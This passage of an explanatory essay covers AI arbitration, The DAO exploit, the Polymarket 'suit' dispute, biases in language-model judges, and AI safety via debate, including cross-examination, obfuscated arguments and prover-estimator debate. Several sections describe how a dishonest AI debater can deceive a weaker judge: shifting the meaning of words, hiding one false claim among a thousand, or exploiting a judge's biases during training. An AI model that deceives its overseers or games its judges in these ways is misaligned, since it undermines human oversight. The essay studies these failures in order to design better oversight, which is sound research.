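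This argument fails if the mistakes tend to favour one side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), lawyers who represent workers already see American employment arbitration as favouring employers, and legal scholars think AI adds to that concern.

Arbitration ends disputes because courts rarely reopen them. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, an American court can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, misbehaved or was biased. It generally cannot examine her reasoning, so the losing party is usually bound by the award even if it contains a bad inference.

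### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained it on its own past awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Other arbitration bodies had issued guidelines on AI, but the association was the first major one to use it to generate awards.

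In the process described on the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each side corrects the summary. The system then analyses the main issues, a human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the system drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final version. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they cannot tell how much of the decision came from the human arbitrator.

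Both parties must agree to use the system, which is partly why it had issued no awards by March 2026, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises "early results" of 35 to 45 per cent lower costs and 20 to 25 per cent faster decisions, but those figures cannot yet be based on many real cases.

The association kept people in the process from the start, mainly to win trust. Quinn Emanuel quotes it as saying that nobody would trust a system where you "press a button, and two seconds later it gives you the answer". There is a legal reason too. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that American courts might not enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

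A human arbitrator can sign a decision that a machine made. In August 2025 a Montreal arbitrator ruled for a health authority in its dispute with a clinic. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it control the decision. It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The health authority may still have had the better case, but the two sides had agreed to let a particular person decide, and he had left too much of the work to a machine.

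An American court might have let a similar award stand. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn one. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without deciding whether arbitrators may do this.

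A California bill, SB 574, would generally prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the Daily Journal expected it to make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of AI laws that includes limits on AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. SB 574 is presumably among them.

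Such a ban protects people who never really chose arbitration, such as employees who had to accept a standard contract. It also stops two construction firms from choosing a cheap machine ruling that both want. Horton thinks a complete ban could conflict with federal law, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

### The DAO

In 2016 thousands of people tried to do without an arbitrator. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep up to date. In May investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. They would vote on which projects to fund, and the program would make the payments. Under the fund's published terms, the code was the whole agreement, and no explanation in ordinary language could add to it or change it.

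The code that let investors leave the fund had a bug. It sent a departing investor her ether before reducing her balance to zero. On 17 June someone withdrew money using a program that requested the same payment again as soon as it received one. The fund had not yet updated the balance, so it paid repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. The fund's rules kept the money in a separate account, where nobody could spend it for about four weeks.

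An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether as a fair reward for using a feature of the code. This argument was defensible under the published terms. The question was exact, the procedure had finished, and anybody could check each payment on the ledger. Most investors still called it theft. They had agreed to the code because they believed the descriptions of what it did, and few of them could have found the bug.

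Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. In an online poll that weighted votes by holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote was in favour, though the voters held only around 5 per cent of all ether. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July. A minority refused, on the principle that "code is law", and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, so the two ledgers still have different records of who owned the money.

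People overrode the program because a large share of Ethereum's users had lost money and there was time to act. In November 2017, however, another bug froze more than 500,000 ether in accounts built with software from the company Parity, and the community declined to rescue them. The owners of that ether could fairly ask why the community had overridden the code for The DAO's investors but not for them.

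### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by trading shares that pay $1 if the prediction is right. In 2025 traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion of 2022. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. Many news outlets called it a suit, and under the market's rules a consensus of credible reporting would decide the outcome.

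The program that pays the winners cannot observe events, so somebody has to enter the result. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit. If nobody objects within a couple of hours, the answer stands and the program pays out. If objections continue, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake.

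This penalty encourages people to vote the way they expect others to. When the answer is obvious, they expect others to vote for the truth, so most questions cause no trouble. But it was not obvious whether the outfit was a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought it met the technical definition but was not what most people mean by the word. In July the token holders voted "no". Angry traders accused large token holders of voting for their own bets, which the rules allowed.

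People had to step back in to decide because the ordinary meaning of "suit" did not settle whether the word covered this jacket, the problem of open texture that Hart illustrated with vehicles in a park. A better camera or more honest voters would not have settled it either. Polymarket could have avoided the argument by defining "suit" in advance, as baseball did with the strike zone, but it would have had to foresee this jacket.

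### Language models as judges

AI developers hand far more decisions to machines than any arbitration service does. Usually, a language model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to compare AI systems and to reward them during training. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, because the model judges more answers than any team of people could read.

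The usual defence of arbitration, that the parties accepted the procedure, does not apply here because the judge is comparing two answers, and developers want the better one to win. Random mistakes do limited damage because they largely average out over thousands of comparisons. Consistent mistakes are worse because a system in training learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

Researchers have known for years that model judges may favour an answer because it comes first (position bias) or because it is longer (verbosity bias). Two studies measured how much of these biases remains. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges from two model families on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead them. They swapped the order of the answers and, separately, added harmless padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*,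 Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven language models 13,251 altered comparisons. They also sent every original comparison twice to subtract the changes in verdict that occur by chance.

| Test | Weaker or older judges | Stronger or newer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change when the answers swap places (Yang and colleagues) | 32% | 12–15% |
| The same, beyond chance (Lukassen and colleagues) | 37% and 21% | at most 6% |
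| Effect of padding (Yang and colleagues) | 55% | about 13% |

The studies used different models and questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. Subtracting chance also lowers the result in the second row. On one set of questions, the 2026 judges in that study changed 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when they saw the same comparison again.

Position bias is now small, and developers can cancel most of what remains by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Verbosity bias has partly reversed. The oldest judge that Lukassen and colleagues tested favored padded answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalized them, despite instructions to ignore length. A good answer with some padding can therefore lose to a worse one without it.

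Tone remains a serious problem for machine judges. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs where one answer was clearer than the other and had a language model rewrite the clearer one to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They also tested eight "decision models", cheaper judges that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 per cent, and the ordinary language models of 2026 were also strongly affected. Some of this effect may reflect sound judgment, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

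### Three judges who make the same mistakes

Important disputes often go to three arbitrators instead of one, and Condorcet's jury theorem suggests doing the same with models. Suppose three judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict 70 per cent of the time. They vote only on the verdict, not on the reasons for it, which avoids the discursive dilemma. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

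If the judges all fail on the same 30 per cent of cases, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues describe them with a model in which questions differ in difficulty. On a question where each judge has a probability q of being right, the majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The model averages this over all questions, with q following a beta distribution whose parameters are ps and (1 − p)s. Here p is the judges' overall accuracy, s = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For p = 0.7, the formula gives:

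| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.1 | 76.2% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

A panel can even do worse than one judge. Suppose every judge is always right on half the questions and right 40 per cent of the time on the other half, which are misleading. Each judge still averages 70 per cent, but the majority is right on only 35.2 per cent of the misleading questions, so the panel's overall accuracy is 67.6 per cent.

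Yang and colleagues built panels by asking one model the same question several times. The correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the other. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Because that model was right less than half the time, independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 per cent, but the votes were so alike that adding more made little difference. The formula's predictions on these pairs were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the calculation that assumes independence.

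In Yang and colleagues' tests, panels of different models also performed worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent, so the obvious remedy of using models from different companies may not be enough. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every possible panel of three from the best five of 16 small models. Single judges were already right almost 90 per cent of the time, and the panels added 0.06 percentage points.

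The clearest evidence that models share mistakes comes from Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). They had models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded, on criteria such as grammar or relevance. From each of seven sets of texts, they took the 12 wrong grades in which a decision model called Jev had been most confident. They then checked how three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had graded the same 84 cases. Of the 252 grades, 242 (96 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many, and no typical panel reliably beat the best single judge.

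Some of the judgments counted as errors may not be wrong. Where the researchers had grades from several people, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on texts those people disagreed about. But the models also made the same mistakes as each other on texts where the people were unanimous. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether the models had learned the same habits from similar training data or lacked conventions that the human graders knew.

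### Are human judges any better?

Human graders also often disagree. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human grader with the average of the others, the two grades were identical 51 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. On essays by English learners, people matched 51 per cent of the time and the three language models only 14 to 30 per cent, because the models graded too harshly. On long answers to questions from the internet, the models did better than the people, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as the models.

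Irrelevant details influence professional judges too. In an experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had German lawyers roll dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose about eight. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that prisoners' chances of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 per cent to almost zero as a session went on, and recovered after the judges took a break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to be heard last before each break, so hunger or fatigue may explain much less of the pattern than it first appeared.

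In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on COMPAS and similar risk-scoring programs. Studies comparing these programs with human judges had mixed results. Courts that adopted the programs changed their decisions only modestly, partly because judges often overrode the advice. The programs are mostly simple statistical formulas, so the review provides little evidence of how well a language model would judge an argument.

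The biases of machines are easier to measure than those of people. A judge asked to sentence the same shoplifter twice would remember the first time, while Lukassen and colleagues could repeat each comparison with one detail changed. Developers can also correct the biases they measure, which may partly explain why position bias has shrunk so much since 2024.

One model may judge millions of answers, and its biases affect all of them. A lawyer gets few chances to learn what sways a particular arbitrator, whereas an AI system in training can try thousands of variations and keep whatever wins. Human judges at least have different weaknesses, so adding a second and third person to a panel may help more than adding a second and third model. If three models all overlook the same flaw in an answer, a fourth will probably overlook it too, unless someone points it out.

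## How could a weak judge settle a debate between stronger AI systems?

In AI debate, a second AI system has a reason to look for flaws in the first one's answer that a judge might overlook. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

### The debate game

Two AI debaters, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Only one can win, and training rewards each debater for winning.

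In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had responded to Bob's first statement by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

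This strict rule keeps debates short. All the points and replies relevant to the holiday form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one branch. That branch is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their best moves. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which is stronger, even if she can't evaluate any of their moves.

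Nobody assigns the debaters a side, and they may give the same answer. Irving and his co-authors hope that both will learn to be honest because lying loses debates. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If Alice gives a false answer, she has to defend it wherever Bob attacks, and he has to expose only one flaw. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true for a given kind of question and judge.

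### Counting primes

The liar's disadvantage is easiest to see in a debate about counting. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. Instead of testing all 100 numbers, the judge asks Alice how many of her primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way. (If a range has an odd number of members, the lower part gets the extra one.)

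| Range in dispute | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 + 11 = 26 | 15 + 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 | 91 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. Alice had to count an extra prime somewhere, though it didn't have to be 91. If she had said 25 and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have named a half with a wrong count.

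Each round halves the range, so the judge's work grows much more slowly than the range does. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds. The debaters have far more to do, since Bob can name the right half only if he knows where Alice's count is wrong.

### Why longer debates can settle harder questions

To find out what such games can do in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. The more moves the debaters get, the more complicated the question that H can help to answer:

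- With no debaters, the judge answers question q alone by computing H(q). This covers the problems in P.
- If Alice offers a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when *there is an x* such that H(q, x) is true. This covers NP.
- If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when *there is an x* such that *for every y*, H(q, x, y) is true.
- If Alice may then reply with z, the answer is yes when *there is an x* such that *for every y there is a z* such that H(q, x, y, z) is true.

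Alice's moves become "there is" because she needs only one good move each turn, while Bob's become "for every" because her claim must hold whatever he says. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE.

Debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such a computation may still run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for the judge to follow, so the debaters use the halving trick from the prime debate. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, Bob says which half of the computation has the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After a polynomial number of rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with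 polynomial memory could search the lines of argument as it searches the lines of play in Hex. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful players convincing a polynomial-time judge to a 1981 paper on "alternating" Turing machines.

### Cross-examination

In a debate in ordinary language, a liar can avoid being caught by changing what their words mean, which H would not allow. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe dishonest debaters doing this repeatedly in debates about physics puzzles that people held at OpenAI in 2019. One of their simpler examples is again about primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, though there are four. She says that three of them are no bigger than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, she can say that she was including 5. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she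 can say that she wasn't including it in the second group. Bob could explain this trick to the judge, but if it relied on a concept that takes pages to define, he would run out of space.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. Bob may question copies of Alice from the moment she made the claim, before she knew which part he would attack. If the copies consistently say "between" excludes 5, Bob attacks the count of two. If they consistently say it includes 5, he attacks the addition. If they contradict each other, he shows the judge both answers. Developers can easily copy an AI system in an earlier state, but for human debaters, one substitute was to use teams of two, with one member of each waiting outside the room.

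In theory, letting a debater question separate copies of its opponent extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2<sup>100</sup> countries, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to make all neighbours different. Her full colouring would be too long for anyone to read. But Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour, and he wins if the colours match. If the copies are making up their answers, he can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree. The argument depends on the copies being unable to communicate and on Bob knowing which of the 2<sup>100</sup> countries to ask about.

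### How little the judge has to read

A similar method also saves the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The paper considers questions that can be answered by a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with s gates outputs 0.

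1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(s) bits, and then three of Alice's values, one for the gate and one for each input.

If the gate is an "and", its inputs are 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1 as its output, she loses. If the circuit's true output is 1 and Alice wrote 0, she must have made at least one such error, because computing every gate correctly would have given 1. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits in total, which is 23 bits for a circuit of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) gates.

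The debaters can also do most of the judge's work. In a debate about any PSPACE problem, the judge's final check is a computation of polynomial size, so Alice can write it out and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit question, whatever the problem, is closer to a minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000), or about 20, bits. If the judge's check needs a circuit with n<sup>2</sup> gates for a question of n bits, the method above takes about 43. Both numbers are far smaller than a million, but Alice still has to write out every gate and Bob has to find the error.

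### Why one persuader is not enough

In 1992, the Israeli computer scientist Adi Shamir published a proof that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the judge can ask random questions. This suggests that a single AI system might be able to prove its answers without an opponent. The proof turns logic into algebra by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 17. The judge asks about randomly chosen numbers, where a false claim about the formula is very unlikely to hold.

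Human judgment has no known formula to turn into algebra, so theorists treat it as an oracle, a source of answers that people can query but not inspect. A lawyer can tell the judge whether a clause in a contract is fair, but she can't supply what the algebraic method needs, which is an answer for when a true-or-false fact is given a value such as 17. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult an oracle. The result holds again when two provers compete, because their game works the same way whatever the oracle contains.

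Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and says they are all fair, but one of them would ruin the client. A lawyer with time to read ten clauses at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If a second AI system is rewarded for pointing it out, she may need to read only that clause.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one prover is enough for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers is wrong. For example, if a false verdict would require lies about more than 5 per cent of a contract's clauses, a random check of 60 clauses would catch at least one lie about 95 per cent of the time. Their full method is more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers. One prover is also enough if the oracle is a sufficiently simple polynomial. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that people make mistakes,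 so a result that depends on every human answer being right is not very meaningful anyway. That is a good argument about a survey of many opinions, but a single answer does matter when one clause of a contract could be ruinous.

Chen and colleagues also doubt debate's assumptions. Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Developers can get equal ability by having a model debate a copy of itself. Whether either copy tells the truth depends on the central claim about lying.

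### Predicting the judge's last word

The researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a related game in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will think about a question in the end. A second model looks for the argument that would move her furthest from that prediction. Suppose the first model predicts that she will end up 40 per cent confident that a bridge has hidden corrosion. The second shows her an old inspection report, and her confidence rises to 70 per cent. The first model learns to account for the report, the second looks for another argument, and they continue until the predictions stop changing. Developers then keep the first model and discard the second. Hubinger compares the stable prediction to a market price that already reflects everything traders might do to move it.

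*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argues that one version of market making can in theory solve every problem that has a decision procedure, however long the procedure takes. Suppose a person wants to know whether a program will answer yes, and one model predicts what she will conclude. She accepts only arguments of the form "one step of the program leads from this state to that one, and the model predicts yes from there", and she checks the step herself. When the program is one step from the end, she can see the answer, so a perfect predictor must predict it correctly. It must then also be right two steps from the end, then three, and so on back to the beginning.

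The proof makes very strong assumptions: the person never makes a mistake, the predictor is perfect, and the arguments may contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for texts of any length. A real predictor would have to work out what a program does after a trillion trillion steps, and the proof doesn't show how. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version built with language models and lists protecting the predictor from false claims among the remaining problems.

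### What perfect play leaves out

A commenter on Hubinger's proofs objected that no physical machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, so none can play the perfect strategies that the safety arguments depend on. Another replied that complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small enough NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, though multiplication is in P. Both points seem right. The proofs help compare the rules of different games, but they are a poor guide to which questions a real debate can settle.

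Irving and colleagues call their results analogies, and they worry that two debaters might both learn to be honest during training and then, with no lies to refute, lose the ability to refute them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. The researchers also found that the halving trick fails for processes that involve chance. In a debate about a simulated economy, Alice could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single false step to point to.

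Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. In some cases, competing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts can learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

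Wrong verdicts can also do more harm in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary training, where a good learner's error rate can fall to about the share of labels that are wrong. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues construct a debate problem that takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes rises to at least the order of d × k. So a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time could leave the debaters wrong far more often than that. They built these cases to show what can go wrong, and ordinary tasks may be easier, but a developer can't assume that a few wrong verdicts will have little effect.

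They also think an AI system's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not than from being able to compute more, which is the usual explanation. If so, Bob may be able to name the false statement, but the judge may have no way to tell that it is false.

### Debate and Leibniz's plan

In a debate, Alice and Bob can argue about a holiday or a contract in ordinary English, and they have to be exact only about the point on which they end up disagreeing. They don't need the complete notation and encyclopedia of definitions that Leibniz thought people needed before they could calculate who was right.

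Sometimes the judge does end up calculating in Leibniz's sense. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob defends it until they are arguing about one inference. Suppose they agree that the free functor is a left adjoint and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't move on to another lemma, because she called this the *first* mistake.

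The debate about the contract ends instead with a person deciding whether a clause is fair. Unlike Leibniz's calculators, who could each repeat the sum, the debaters cannot repeat the judge's decision for themselves. In the theory, the oracle's answer is correct by definition, so the theorems about the game would still be true if a real judge misunderstood the last clause and the wrong debater won. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggest a majority vote among several judges, which would help only if the judges did not share the same bias.

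In this respect, debate is closer to arbitration than to calculation. It improves on ordinary arbitration because the debaters do most of the searching for the one point that decides the case, so the arbitrator can spend all her time on that point.

### When there is not enough time

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take longer to settle than the debate allows. If the judge had to choose an answer anyway, nobody could tell whether it was well founded. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the claim that ignorance is justified.

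Debaters could test the claim that a question is too complex to settle within the debate. Suppose the question is which player wins a board game with perfect play, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve in that time. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold him off. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. If he doesn't, she has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate. This is a proof only if both play perfectly, since a real Alice might just be better at stalling.

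In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To refute this, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset. Likewise, a debater asked about the bridge's corrosion could win by arguing that one scan is not enough to tell.

Debate is useless if a debater can win any argument by saying that nobody can know, so the judge must not accept that claim too easily. Developers would notice if debaters kept winning this way. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice confidently answers a question she should have called unanswerable and Bob cannot convince the judge that it is unanswerable.

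## When can an honest AI debater still lose?

In the debate about counting primes, Bob won because he knew which of Alice's counts was wrong. In another debate, he might know that her answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. For example, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1 whenever p is an odd prime. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without giving its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run a more reliable version of this test on a number with hundreds of digits, but if the number is the product of two large, well-chosen primes, nobody has published a practical way to find them.

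### One false claim in a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses the number RSA-2048 to illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither side can locate with the effort available. In the example, Alice says that RSA-2048 has no factors. She divides the range where its smaller factor could lie into two equally likely parts and claims that neither part contains one. Bob has run a test showing that the number has factors, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, he attacks a true claim and loses. If he guesses right, Alice divides that part in two again. After ten rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024, and the remaining range is still far too long to search.

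Bob can support his answer with a proof that the test works, but Alice can reply that his proof must contain an error, even though she can't find it. The judge then has two long arguments to compare. Every step she checks in Bob's is correct, and so is almost every step she checks in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are known to be hard to find. They were more worried by the physics debates they ran with human debaters, on questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, for every question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

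Their recipe is easiest to follow in logic. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but Bob cannot tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way from a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

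Honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones, and a single error can ruin them just as easily. Barnes and Christiano drafted two honest physics arguments, each of which already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent confident to rule for the honest side on the final claims. A physicist may know the right answer because she has solved hundreds of similar problems, but that experience is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

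The problem means that debate can settle much less than the theory suggested. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE, and with cross-examination they could settle harder ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with realistic limits can establish little more than what they could write out in full.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules that work within that limit, called doubly-efficient debate. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step must be small enough for a person to judge, and Bob must be able to predict what the person would say, so he can find any error by reading through the steps. Alice can't claim that a huge range contains no factors unless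 she writes out the work that shows it.

An honest debater who follows these rules can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The guarantee covers every question whose answer a very patient person could check by reading the full argument, provided the argument's length is polynomial in the length of the question.

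Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgments that vary from person to person. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

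The protocol works well only if small shifts in people's answers cannot add up to a large shift in the conclusion. Even when the conclusion shifts no more than the answers do, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step. The researchers proved a version of the protocol's theorem in Lean, so the mathematics is reliable. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, but it doesn't establish how many a developer could afford.

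A bigger drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI system can follow but far too long in a form people can judge. If the length of the human version grew with the cube of the length of the AI version, a 1,000-step argument would become a billion steps long. A programmer under these rules would have to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

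### Betting against Bob's probabilities

The same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that Alice could go back to dividing a question into parts and exploring only some of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected rules, which in outline are:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
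2. Alice divides the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then divides that subclaim in turn.
4. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, the judge decides it. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she named the wrong direction.

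Alice also scores in earlier rounds if she shows that Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with the probabilities he gives its parts. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost to Bob's earlier lies.

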